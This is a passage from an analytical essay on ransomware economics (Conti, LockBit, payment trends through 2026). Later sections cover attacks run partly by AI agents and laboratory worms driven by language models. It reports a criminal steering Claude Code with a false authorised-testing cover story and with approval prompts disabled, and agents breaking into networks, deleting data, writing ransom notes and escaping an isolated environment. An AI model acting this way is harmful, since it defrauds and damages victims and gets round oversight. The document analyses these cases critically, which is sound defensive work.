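| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

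That is about $1,800 a person, or $10 an hour. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 a month, experienced criminals on the forums mocked the offer, and a manager explained that good workers could soon earn $5,000 to $10,000, according to it-sa 365 (2022). Conti also recruited through ordinary Russian job sites, and some recruits did not know what the business was. They asked why their employer had no name and paid them in cryptocurrency.

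Ruellan and colleagues sorted the conversations into five topics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. The topics were business, technical matters, management, malware, and customer service or problem solving. Of the 137 people who had written enough to analyse, 96% discussed all five. They conclude that most members were all-rounders and that a large ransomware group needs many skills besides technical ones.

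The second conclusion, that office work was important, is better supported than the first. The first is open to doubt because a programmer who complained about his pay and asked a manager for a server would have touched on several topics while doing only one job, and Mango's budget shows teams with distinct specialities. Gray, Cable and colleagues, who read all the messages, also found that the people at the centre of the network were managers who approved expenses, arranged salaries and chased staff for their wallet addresses. Much of the work was tedious upkeep, like the work of running booter services.

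A hundred people working full time for two years would put in about 400,000 hours. Ruellan and colleagues cite a count of more than 700 successful attacks, which works out to at most 570 hours per attack. Chainalysis put the number of organisations attacked in the thousands, and 2,000 victims would mean 200 hours each. Neither figure includes the work of outside affiliates. A similar calculation for Mirai gave 19 seconds per device.

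### What Conti earned

Estimates of Conti's income range from $78 million to $2.7 billion. The lowest comes from Gray, Cable and colleagues, who began with $20.5 million in ransoms that were already public or appeared in the chats. In about half of these cases, the money was immediately split between two wallets in an exact proportion, most often 20% for Conti's core group and 80% for the affiliate who had attacked the victim. They then looked for other payments that were split in the same way, came from a mainstream exchange or one large unidentified source, and could be followed to a later transfer to a wallet in the chats. These added $57.4 million.

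They also added up $31.2 million of expenses, mostly salaries. They describe Conti as highly profitable, but if the core group had kept only 20% of every ransom, its share of the $78 million would have been about $16 million, half of what it spent. So either Conti's own employees carried out many attacks without sharing the proceeds, or the researchers missed a lot of income, which they think likely. Chainalysis's figure of $180 million for 2021 would leave the core group $36 million at the same rate, enough to cover the expenses.

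The $2.7 billion figure for 2021, which Ruellan and colleagues repeat from the security company Cyberint, cannot be right. Chainalysis traced only about $983 million to all ransomware groups that year, going by the totals in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*.

Despite its wealth, Conti had trouble spending its money, and members discussed travelling from city to city to find banks where they could cash out, according to Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us*. On 21 February 2022, shortly before the leak, managers announced that the boss had gone into hiding and that they could not pay everyone. They asked employees to take two to three months off, The Intercept (2022) reported. Conti later carried out one more big attack, on the government of Costa Rica, and then broke up. The Nightly's *Conti leaks* reports that German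 police have since identified Stern as Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian wanted since 2012.

### One extortion, step by step

Ransomware groups now often begin by buying access to company networks from initial access brokers, who collect and sell working passwords and other entry points. The Center for Internet Security's *The Conti Leaks* explains that buying access lets a group spend its time attacking more victims.

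An intruder then explores the network, gains administrator rights, and disables defences and backups. Next, the group steals data so that it can still threaten the victim if the victim is able to restore its files. After the theft, the ransomware encrypts the machines and leaves a note with a link to a private chat. If the victim pays, the group launders the money.

| Step | Mostly automated | Mostly human work |
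|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Collecting passwords from infected computers | Checking, selling and choosing access |
| Exploring the network | Listing machines and files | Getting past defences, finding what matters |
| Stealing data | Copying the files | Deciding which files would hurt the victim |
| Locking data | Encrypting files, leaving the note | Preparing a version for the victim's systems |
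| Negotiating | Opening the chat, sending the first message | Setting the price, bargaining, supplying the key |
| Laundering | Creating wallet addresses | Moving coins through exchanges and banks |

Software did the repetitive part of every step, but people made most of the choices that depended on the victim. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from LockBit, another large ransomware group, that could copy itself across a victim's network like a worm. The program relied on passwords that the intruder had already collected there, so it could not spread to the next company.

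Negotiation was also partly routine. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 of LockBit's chats and found that the same stages recurred, which suggests that the attackers followed a script. But bargaining could bring in more than any fixed ransom would. The largest payment that Gray, Cable and colleagues found, made in March 2020, was $9.5 million, about three times what CryptoLocker earned from 7,000 victims.

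### LockBit and the affiliate model

Ransomware as a service means leasing ransomware to affiliates for a share of the ransom. LockBit, which appeared in 2019, became the most widely used service of this kind.

Affiliates logged in to a web panel, entered their target's details and received a version of the ransomware made for that target. The panel also hosted the chats. Most groups collect the ransom and then pay the affiliate, but LockBit let the affiliate collect it and pass on 20%. Affiliates couldn't simply keep the whole ransom because only LockBit's administrator could supply the program that unlocked the files.

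In Herley's terms, this arrangement puts a scalable business on top of a targeted one. The operator's software costs little more to provide to 200 affiliates than to 100, but each affiliate still has to work on each victim. The affiliates bear the risk of wasted effort, and much of their effort was wasted. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the investigation of LockBit, published figures from the group's own systems in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates used LockBit to build more than 7,000 attacks, and at least 2,110 victims entered into some negotiation. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates never received a ransom, although they had paid thousands to join. By contrast, one affiliate built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims.

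The National Crime Agency found that LockBit did not always keep its promises to victims who paid. Some received a decryption program that did not work, and LockBit did not routinely delete the data it had stolen.

In February 2024, police from 11 countries acted against LockBit and seized 11,000 domains, according to Fortune (2024). The National Crime Agency, which had already infiltrated the group's systems, announced the operation on LockBit's own website. Police arrested two people. AP News' *Law enforcement agencies disrupt prolific ransomware group LockBit* (2024) reported that officials put LockBit's takings at $120 million from thousands of victims. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named the group's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him, which also made it legally risky for victims in those countries to pay the group.

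By then only 69 affiliates were active, and monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Chainalysis, quoted by Castaño and colleagues, later estimated that LockBit's income had dropped by almost 80%. The next operator could simply reinfect Aisuru's devices, but LockBit depended on experienced criminals trusting its administrator, and those criminals could take their skills to another group.

### What was left of LockBit in 2025

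LockBit opened a cheaper version of its panel in December 2024 and let in almost anyone who paid $777. In May 2025, someone broke into the panel and published its database, which covers just over four months. Of the 75 accounts, 62 were labeled "newbie". The database stored passwords unencrypted, and some were as easy to guess as "Lockbit123".

Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, matched the chats to Bitcoin's public records. They confirmed 118 victims, of whom 81 negotiated and 18 paid a total of $2.46 million. One ransom made up $2.1 million of that, and the other 17 averaged about $21,000. LockBit's share came to about $466,000, and the joining fees would have added at most $57,000.

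The researchers report that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54% before the police operation to 11.5% afterwards. This comparison mixes two things. The 54% is the share of *affiliates* who had built an attack and received at least one ransom, while the 11.5% is based on individual attacks. Counting affiliates both times gives a smaller but still large fall:

| | June 2022 to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
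|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 54 |
| Received at least one ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Share of attack builders who received a ransom | 54% | 19% |

Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the earlier affiliates had 20 months to find a victim who would pay and the later ones had four. The later affiliates were also beginners. LockBit's administrator dismissed the panel as an insignificant part of the business, though the rest of the business was also small by then.

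Anyone could buy the same software as an expert for $777. Of the 75 affiliates, 54 used it to build an attack, but few were able to make money from it. Success also depended on the administrator, who had to join each negotiation to unlock a few sample files and then deliver the decryption program. Affiliates told victims to wait for the "boss", sometimes until the next day.

### More victims and less money

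Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments to ransomware groups in 2025, 8% less than in 2024 (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). The number of victims that groups claimed on their websites rose by 50%.

| Year | Total payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
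| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | about 28% |

The payment rates for 2022 to 2024 come from Chainalysis, as reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Taken at face value, they imply that about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, even though the number of victims rose by half. Since total payments fell only slightly, the average payment must have risen by somewhat more than a third.

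The median payment rose far more, from $12,738 to $59,556. A few very large ransoms would hardly move the median, so the rise fits better with the disappearance of many small payments. If so, it was a bad time for attackers to pursue smaller companies. Corsin Camichel, who runs the service that counted the claimed victims, says that groups have turned to small and medium-sized firms because they assume these pay faster. He thinks attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns".

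Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the drop to a glut of stolen passwords, and to automation and AI tools that make access easier to collect. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives an average asking price of $671 for 2025.

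Access was never a large part of the cost of ransomware, so cheaper access did not make it more profitable. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms, and some of the brokers' income came from other brokers or from criminals with other aims. A worm like WannaCry needs an expensive exploit, but a crew that carries out the rest of the attack by hand can start with one working password. The cheap access was also often poor. Darkweb IQ says many of the entry points on the market are hard to use, while administrator-level access to a large company still sells at a premium.

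Victims also had less reason to pay. In a 2026 survey by the security company Sophos, 66% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted recovered it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year. If a victim has good backups, the group can only threaten to publish the stolen data, and the LockBit investigation had shown that paying did not guarantee its deletion. Chainalysis also credits faster responses to attacks, stricter regulation and police action for the fall in payments. As large groups broke up, as many as 85 smaller ones took their place. Victims have little evidence that a new group will restore their files if they pay, though nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

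CL0P, another ransomware group, tried to avoid having to attack each victim separately. It bought an exploit for a product that many companies used to store files, stole as much as it could before anyone noticed, and then demanded money from each company without encrypting anything. Its first campaign of this kind, in early 2021, affected more than 100 organisations. According to *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), by the ransomware response company Coveware, about 25% of them paid, and the group probably earned tens of millions of dollars from an exploit that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. Coveware argues that the method has since become much less effective. CL0P had used it five times by the end of 2025, and victims had learned to judge what had actually been stolen and how much its publication would harm them.

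### How reliable the counts are

The totals are lower bounds that grow as Chainalysis identifies more wallets. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and now puts it at $892 million. It expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, which could turn the 8% fall into a small rise. The 2022 figure grew by 24% after it was first published, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

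The number of victims is less reliable because it comes mostly from the websites of criminal groups, which have an interest in looking busy. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied other groups' lists in 2025. LockBit did the same after the police operation. False listings add victims but no payments, so they raise the count of attacks and lower the payment rate. This may explain part of the drop from 63.8% to 28%, after two years in which the rate had fallen by seven or eight points. It cannot explain all of the drop, since Arete also saw fewer of its clients paying.

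Other sources give very different rates depending on whom they count:

| Source | Share who paid | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, payments in 2025 | about 28% | $59,556 (median) |
| Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches | 31% | |
| Sophos's 2026 survey, victims with encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 (median) |
| GuidePoint's clients, July to September 2026 | 21% | $321,000 (average) |

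The Verizon figure is from Trent (2026), *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*. Sophos's median is 13 times Chainalysis's, probably because the organisations Sophos surveys are much larger than the typical victim. The payment rate in its survey has also stayed near 50% for four years, so the collapse Chainalysis reports does not appear among victims whose data attackers encrypted.

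Cases handled by GuidePoint, a security company that negotiates for ransomware victims, are a small example of attackers' income falling as attacks increased. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company handled 18 negotiations in the third quarter of 2025, and half of those clients paid an average of $240,000, or about $2.2 million in all. A year later it handled 29, and about six clients paid an average of $321,000, or $1.9 million in all. The attackers had 61% more victims to negotiate with but took in about 11% less. One large payment more or less would change the result.

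### Ransomware in 2026

Three counts of claimed ransomware victims each reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Check Point found 2,830, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, GuidePoint found 2,760, and the research site Comparitech found 2,627, according to Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*. The counts are within 8% of one another, but their agreement is little evidence of how many claims are true, because all three probably rely on much the same criminal websites.

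The business has also become less concentrated. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) found that a few organised gangs dominated ransomware. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the ten most active groups accounted for less than half of the claimed victims, and several well-known organisations refused large demands.

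Some groups have responded by putting more work into each victim. Chainalysis reports that they phone the victim company's employees and customers, or read the stolen files to make their threats more specific. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes groups that target senior partners at American law firms. The attackers study a partner's profile on the firm's website, then email and phone the partner with a story tailored to it until the partner gives them access to the firm's data. This takes manual work on each target and, unlike a worm, needs no exploit or self-spreading malware. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of the 100 largest American law firms, though it sells help to victims and admits that it is trying to frighten its readers.

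## Ransomware attacks run by AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, three companies reported attacks in which a language model seems to have made some of the decisions that people made in ransomware groups like Conti. People were more involved in some of these attacks than in others. None of the companies reported that a victim had paid.

### One operator and 17 organisations

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that a criminal was using Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs code from plain-language instructions, to steal data and demand money from the victims. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and did not encrypt the victims' files.

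The criminal had written a guide that Claude Code consulted throughout the campaign. It gave a cover story that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. It also listed preferred methods, rules for choosing targets and a seven-step checklist for each new network. According to Anthropic's reconstruction of the instructions, the criminal supplied access details for some networks and told the agent to move on to the next victim after finishing each one. The criminal had also switched off the prompts that would have asked for approval of Claude Code's actions. But Anthropic also describes Claude giving "real-time assistance" during break-ins, which suggests that the criminal was often present.

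Claude Code scanned thousands of systems that companies use for remote access and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. Inside a network, it found the important servers and collected passwords. When security software blocked its programs, it wrote new ones. The operator gave it a guide with preferences, but Anthropic says the model made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take.

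The AI agent then did work that Conti had given to analysts and negotiators. It read the stolen financial records, worked out how much to ask for, and wrote each victim a ransom note citing exact financial figures, staff numbers and regulations the victim might have broken. The notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. The agent also wrote "profit plans" comparing ways to make money from the same data, such as extorting the organisation, selling the records to other criminals, or threatening individuals whose details appeared in them.

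Herley's targeted attacker had to identify a worthwhile victim before spending hours on the attack. This operator could instead break into whatever the scans showed to be open and have the model estimate afterwards what each victim could pay. That order makes sense only if a break-in takes little human work.

The human labour involved is hard to estimate. If the operator worked 12 hours a day for 30 days, the total would be 360 hours, or about 21 for each of the 17 organisations, compared with somewhere between 200 and 570 per victim for Conti. That would be a saving of about nine-tenths, which is probably too high, because Conti's hours included writing its own software, negotiating and laundering money, while Anthropic does not say how far the operator got with each victim. Still, a lone intruder working by hand would have struggled to attack 17 organisations in a month.

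Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what had once taken a team, and that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*. He was talking about a sophisticated criminal, and the guide suggests one, since somebody had to know which methods to list and in what order to use them. The case is better evidence that AI increases a capable criminal's output than that it makes a beginner capable, although Anthropic draws both conclusions from its cases of misuse.

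The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic says some were higher. It reports no payments. If a quarter of the victims had paid, as Coveware estimated for CL0P's first data-theft campaign, four payments would have brought in $300,000 to $2 million. But by 2025 fewer victims were paying for a promise not to publish stolen data, and a single operator would have had to negotiate with all of them within the same few weeks. Anthropic ended the campaign, at least on its own service, by banning the operator's accounts. It also began developing software to recognise similar use.

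### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig published what it considers the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) gives that name to the operator, the person or group responsible for the attack, though many news reports have used it for the AI agent.

The attack, in late June, began on a machine running Langflow, a free program for building applications on top of language models. The agent got in through an old flaw in Langflow that lets a stranger run code on the machine. It then searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, the keys to cloud accounts and AI services, and other systems it could reach from there.

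The agent's main target was a separate server that held a company's databases and the settings its other programs depended on. The agent encrypted 1,342 of these settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. Over the whole attack, Sysdig recorded more than 600 distinct payloads, or pieces of code sent to run on a target, each with a recognisable purpose.

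That number alone does not show that a model ran the attack. An ordinary script can send 600 payloads in a few minutes, and a person can send them over several days. Clark says only that they came in "a compressed window". An investigator has to rule out both a script and a person. The best evidence is sensible responses to unexpected problems, which count against a script, made at a speed that counts against a person.

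Clark's main example is a login that failed. The agent had given itself an administrator account on the server, and Sysdig's records show what happened next to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | The agent creates the account |
| 19:34:36 | It tries to log in and fails |
| 19:34:48 | It tries a common default login and prepares a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | It deletes the account and creates it again by a different method |
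| 19:35:18 | It logs in successfully |

The first method had probably stored a blank password. The 15 lines of code that fixed this arrived 31 seconds after the failed login. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the result, work out the cause and write the correction. A script might have been as fast, but its author would have had to foresee this fault.

The agent also adapted elsewhere in the attack. When a storage system replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next payload could read that format. When a database refused a deletion because other data depended on it, the agent dealt with the dependency and tried again. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) identifies this ability to adapt as the difference between an agent and older attack automation. The security company NCC Group also noted the ability.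 By contrast, when a password failed, Mirai's devices could only try another from their list.

The second piece of evidence is the plain-language notes in the payloads, which explained what each step was for. One list of databases to delete was headed "High-ROI databases to drop", meaning those with the highest return on investment. Similar notes in the cryptojacking campaign ShadowRay 2.0 showed only that a model had probably written the code at some point. JADEPUFFER's notes are stronger evidence because they included details learned during the attack, such as which database was the largest, so the model must have been writing, or at least revising, the code while the attack was under way.

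Clark also says that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read ordinary text on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This would be good evidence that the attack was not scripted, but Clark does not quote the text or describe what the agent did, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing the evidence is.

### A decoy and an unexplained password

Clark describes that text as "planted", which suggests that Sysdig left it there as a test and that the Langflow machine was a decoy, though Sysdig never calls it one. He also says that a stolen file stayed "inside the jail", where the system logged it as "a captured artifact". The machine was still open to the same attack after Sysdig published its report, by which time the owner of a real one would presumably have repaired it.

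If the first server was a decoy, the evidence that a model was acting would be just as strong, and the decoy would explain why Sysdig's records are so complete. But breaking into a machine left open on purpose is little evidence of how the agent would do against a defended network. Sysdig would also have seen the second server mainly through the commands that the agent sent by way of the decoy. Clark describes the second server as a real company's production system but doesn't name the company.

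The agent logged in to that server's database with the password of its most powerful account. Sysdig did not see the agent find the password, and Clark's report lists its origin as unknown. Later accounts were more definite. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* says this gap indicated that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, an excerpt from a TechCrunch story, says someone had obtained it separately and handed it to the operation. This is the most likely explanation, and such passwords are for sale, but it is an inference, made because Sysdig never saw the agent find the password.

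Clark told CyberScoop that a person had also chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and pointed the agent at its target. So "end-to-end" fits what the agent did once somebody had given it a target and probably a password. Choosing targets and getting passwords were among the jobs that people had done in ransomware crews, and the password may have been the hardest thing to get.

It is also unclear which model the agent used. CyberScoop reports evidence of several models, but the only AI companies Clark's report names are those whose keys the agent searched for on the victim's systems.

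### A ransom that nobody could have earned

The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and, according to Clark, never saved it or sent it anywhere. The operator would then have had no key to give a victim who paid. The operator's own records might still contain a copy, because the agent was evidently reading the output of its other commands. Even with the key, the victim could not have recovered the databases that the agent had deleted. In one of its notes, the agent claimed that the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that anything had been copied there.

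The payment address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it appears throughout the text on which language models train. The model may have reproduced it from memory, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and its owner has moved every deposit on immediately. The operator might own it. Sysdig could not tell which explanation was right because it had not seen the operator's instructions to the agent. Nothing links the deposits to this attack, so their total can't be used to estimate JADEPUFFER's income.

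Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, saw the lost key and the missing payment address as the mistakes of an amateur. He complained in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) that many reports focused on the model and forgot the person directing it. He worried that this puts some of the blame on the software and leads people to believe that it chooses its own targets.

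Clark concluded that the barrier to running ransomware had fallen from skill to the cost of running an agent, which is close to nothing on a stolen AI account. The JADEPUFFER case supports this for breaking in and destroying data, at least on neglected systems with old flaws, but not for making money. WannaCry's makers had failed at the same stage because they could not match payments to victims. A person who checked JADEPUFFER's plan before it ran would probably have asked where the encryption key was going.

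### The second attack

The operator had corrected some of this by the time the agent returned to the Langflow machine, a few weeks at most after the first attack. Sysdig identified the same operator from the contact address in the new ransom note (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*, published on 20 July). A purpose-built program, ENCFORGE, had replaced the improvised encryption. It protected its keys so that only the holder of a separate secret key could unlock the files, so the operator would now have been able to sell the victim a way to recover them.

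ENCFORGE searched for about 180 file types, including formats used to store AI models and their training data. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one such model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. The program could not copy data out, so a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay. Clark notes that a model's backup may be weeks or months out of date, but many companies presumably keep copies of finished models elsewhere.

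The agent first tried and failed to download ENCFORGE to the machine. It then wrote a series of scripts to get the program out of the isolated environment where Langflow was running and onto the underlying computer. Each script corrected a fault in the one before, and the agent had a complete version in under five and a half minutes. Clark sees this as the same ability as the 31-second repair, applied to a harder problem.

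Whether it worked is unclear. Clark calls the result a working escape, but he does not explain how the scripts could have copied a file that never arrived, and he does not report any locked files. Sysdig's researchers got their copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server. If the Langflow machine was a decoy, it held nothing of value to lock.

The return visit also suggests that nobody was watching the agent closely. Sysdig had just published a detailed account of the first attack, including the address it came from, and the second attack came from the same address. An attentive operator would have had good reason to change the address and avoid the Langflow machine. Somebody had put work into the attack, since ENCFORGE was a more serious program than anything used in June, though Sysdig could not say how much of it a person wrote. In early July Clark said that Sysdig had not seen the operator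 attack other victims.

### The 3AM attack on British schools

In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on a group of British schools that it thought a person and an AI model had carried out together. The attacker was an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware service whose software first appeared in 2023. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu distinguishes attacks in which a model writes the malware, those in which human programmers use AI to work faster, and those in which AI runs the break-in itself, choosing commands and reading the results. He places this attack partly in the last category.

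The attack lasted from 10 to 19 September. Bitdefender could not determine how the affiliate got in. The affiliate's first recorded action was to steal passwords from the schools' backup system. On 14 September the affiliate created two hidden administrator accounts, and later copied 40 financial files. On the last day, the affiliate linked three of the schools' separate networks within about three hours, so one account could reach all three. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, reports that the affiliate reached 50 machines and encrypted 37.

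The main evidence that a model wrote the commands is a series of retries on 13 September, after the affiliate failed to run something on another machine. The same command was repeated after 41 seconds. A version with one small change followed 49 seconds later, and a complete rewrite using a different Windows tool 47 seconds after that. Each of the nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, however large the change. A person needs longer to rewrite a command than to alter one detail, whereas a model can do either in about the same time.

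Moving on to a new task took minutes, and simpler commands earlier that day had come two to 16 minutes apart. Bitdefender attributes this timing to a person who read the results and chose each task, and a model that kept trying until the task succeeded. Other signs of a model included numbered revisions of one script and a request to the backup software whose login method did not match the manufacturer's manual, a typical mistake for a model working from memory.

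The gaps could have other explanations. An experienced intruder may have had the second version ready in a file. Part of each gap may also have been time spent waiting for the failed command to return, which would make the gaps more alike whether a person or a model was writing. Nine retries are a small sample. The long pauses between tasks are also ambiguous, because a model may take longer to plan a new task than to correct an old one.

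Baciu acknowledges a larger uncertainty, which is that Bitdefender had no access to the affiliate's machine and so could not tell which model was involved, or whether a person was copying messages between the model and the schools' network. The 40 seconds in this case is long enough for that, whereas JADEPUFFER's corrections came 12 and 19 seconds apart, too fast for much copying and pasting. If a person was copying the messages, the affiliate was using a chatbot as an adviser, and a person saw and passed on every command.

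Some accounts made the case sound more certain than it was. Coker reports that the researchers considered the linking of the networks the clearest example of the hybrid approach. Baciu calls it the clearest example of this kind of work, but describes the idea that a model suits such work as "interpretation and not a finding". Ahmed (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack*, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*, more cautiously described AI involvement as "possible".

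Bitdefender judged that this division of labour made economic sense for attackers and expected it to become more common in 2027. There is little evidence of a saving. The nine retries took between six and 15 minutes in total. If a person would have needed five times as long, the model saved at most an hour in an attack that lasted ten days. It may have saved more time on work that left no such pattern, including the scripts and the linking of the networks.

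The affiliate also did not use the model to act faster than the schools' defenders. Five days passed between the creation of the hidden accounts and the linking of the networks. Attacks like JADEPUFFER's may be faster. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24, who, commenting on JADEPUFFER, warned that an agent might do in minutes what takes an experienced attacker several hours, which would leave defenders less time to respond.

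Bitdefender had seen the techniques many times, and the affiliate needed no more skill or money than ransomware affiliates already have. Bitdefender has not said how much the affiliate demanded or whether the schools paid.

### What the investigators could see, and what they sell

Anthropic runs the model that the extortionist used, so it could read the conversations and did not have to infer that a model was involved. It could not directly see what happened outside its service, such as the payments or any work the extortionist did without Claude. Outsiders have to trust its account, because the conversations are private and the instructions and ransom notes it published are simulations.

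Sysdig and Bitdefender worked from the victims' side, where a command looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so they had to infer the author from timing, style and responses to errors. Sysdig published many of the commands with their exact times, which let other analysts examine the reasoning. Walton questioned how much credit the model deserved for the JADEPUFFER attack, but did not dispute that it had carried out the attack.

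All three companies have a commercial interest in the story. Sysdig and Bitdefender sell protection against attacks like these, and being first to document a new kind of attack brings publicity. Clark also directs customers to Sysdig's own detection rules in the second report. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a report that Claude can do the work of a criminal team makes its safeguards look weak but its model look capable. The admissions that weaken a company's own main claim therefore deserve the most trust, such as Clark's statement that the password's origin was unknown, or Baciu's that someone might have been copying and pasting.

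The public cases are also unlikely to be typical. Investigators on the victims' side notice a model when it leaves explanatory notes or makes corrections unusually fast, and an operator can remove the notes, as the attackers behind ShadowRay 2.0 did at one point. The record may therefore include careless criminals like JADEPUFFER's operator but miss competent ones who use AI. Investigators who expect AI may also see it in ordinary attacks by people who work quickly and keep tidy scripts.

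## Laboratory worms driven by language models

None of the criminals' AI agents described so far is known to have copied itself to a victim's machine and continued operating from there. In 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether an agent could do this. Both groups' worms spread without human help, though only among machines the researchers had made easy to break into.

### A worm in a network of 33 machines

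*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026 by Jonas Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and three other institutions, describes a worm that makes its decisions using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Guan's team released it into an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four stood in for devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were mistakes such as default or reused passwords.

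The researchers ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started from a single machine and lasted seven days, with nobody directing the worm.

| | Machines, average per run | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm left a running copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper's introduction gives the second share as 73.8% of the network, which Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, rounded to nearly three-quarters. But 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 of 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. This small error doesn't change the paper's conclusions.

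Most single attempts failed. The paper's results for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about a third. The researchers report a rate of 44%, which probably leaves out attempts where the worm never found the weakness. The worm made up for its failures by trying again, often from a different copy. On two machines, it succeeded only once in about 50 attempts each.

The model was better at finding a machine's weakness than at exploiting it. When it found the weakness but still failed, the cause was a fault in its own attack code two-thirds of the time. It succeeded in eight of 30 attempts to exploit the flaw that WannaCry used. WannaCry came with working code for that flaw and reached about 230,000 computers in seven hours, while the Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half of its 33 computers.

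### Attacks written for each target

Older worms carry a list of attacks that their makers fixed in advance. Mirai had 62 logins to try, and WannaCry depended on one leaked set of exploits. However long the list, a machine that matches nothing on it is safe from that worm, no matter how often the worm returns. The Toronto worm instead examines each machine, guesses at a weakness, writes an attack, and changes the attack or the guess if the attack fails.

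The researchers argue that this ends the trade-off between tailoring attacks and reaching many victims. A worm that tailors its own attacks would reach as many victims as Herley's scalable attacker, with some of the targeted attacker's success rate.

The make-up of the test network gives a rough idea of how much a worm could gain by tailoring its attacks to each machine. Ten of the 33 machines could be entered through a published software flaw, so an older worm carrying ten ready-made exploits might have got into those. The other 23 required a password or a mistake in how that particular machine was set up. A fixed list of attacks is much less useful there, although Mirai spread through default passwords and NotPetya collected and reused passwords. On at least two of the 23, the researchers gave the worm a login at the start. They did not run an older kind of worm on the same network, so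 nobody knows how far it would have got.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control of these in 41 of 67 attempts. The test network had no direct internet access, although Goldman says the worm read new security advisories online. The worm used material that the researchers had made available, which included public attack instructions for two of the flaws. So the test is good evidence that the worm can follow newly published instructions, but weaker evidence that it can work out an attack from only a description of a flaw. Following instructions may be enough to do harm, since many WannaCry victims had not installed a patch released 59 days earlier.

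A worm like this would also avoid what Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle to large worms, the need for an exploit as rare and powerful as WannaCry's. It uses ordinary weaknesses and relies on there being many of them. The Toronto researchers' worm did not look for undiscovered flaws, and they point out that most real attacks use known flaws and mistakes anyway.

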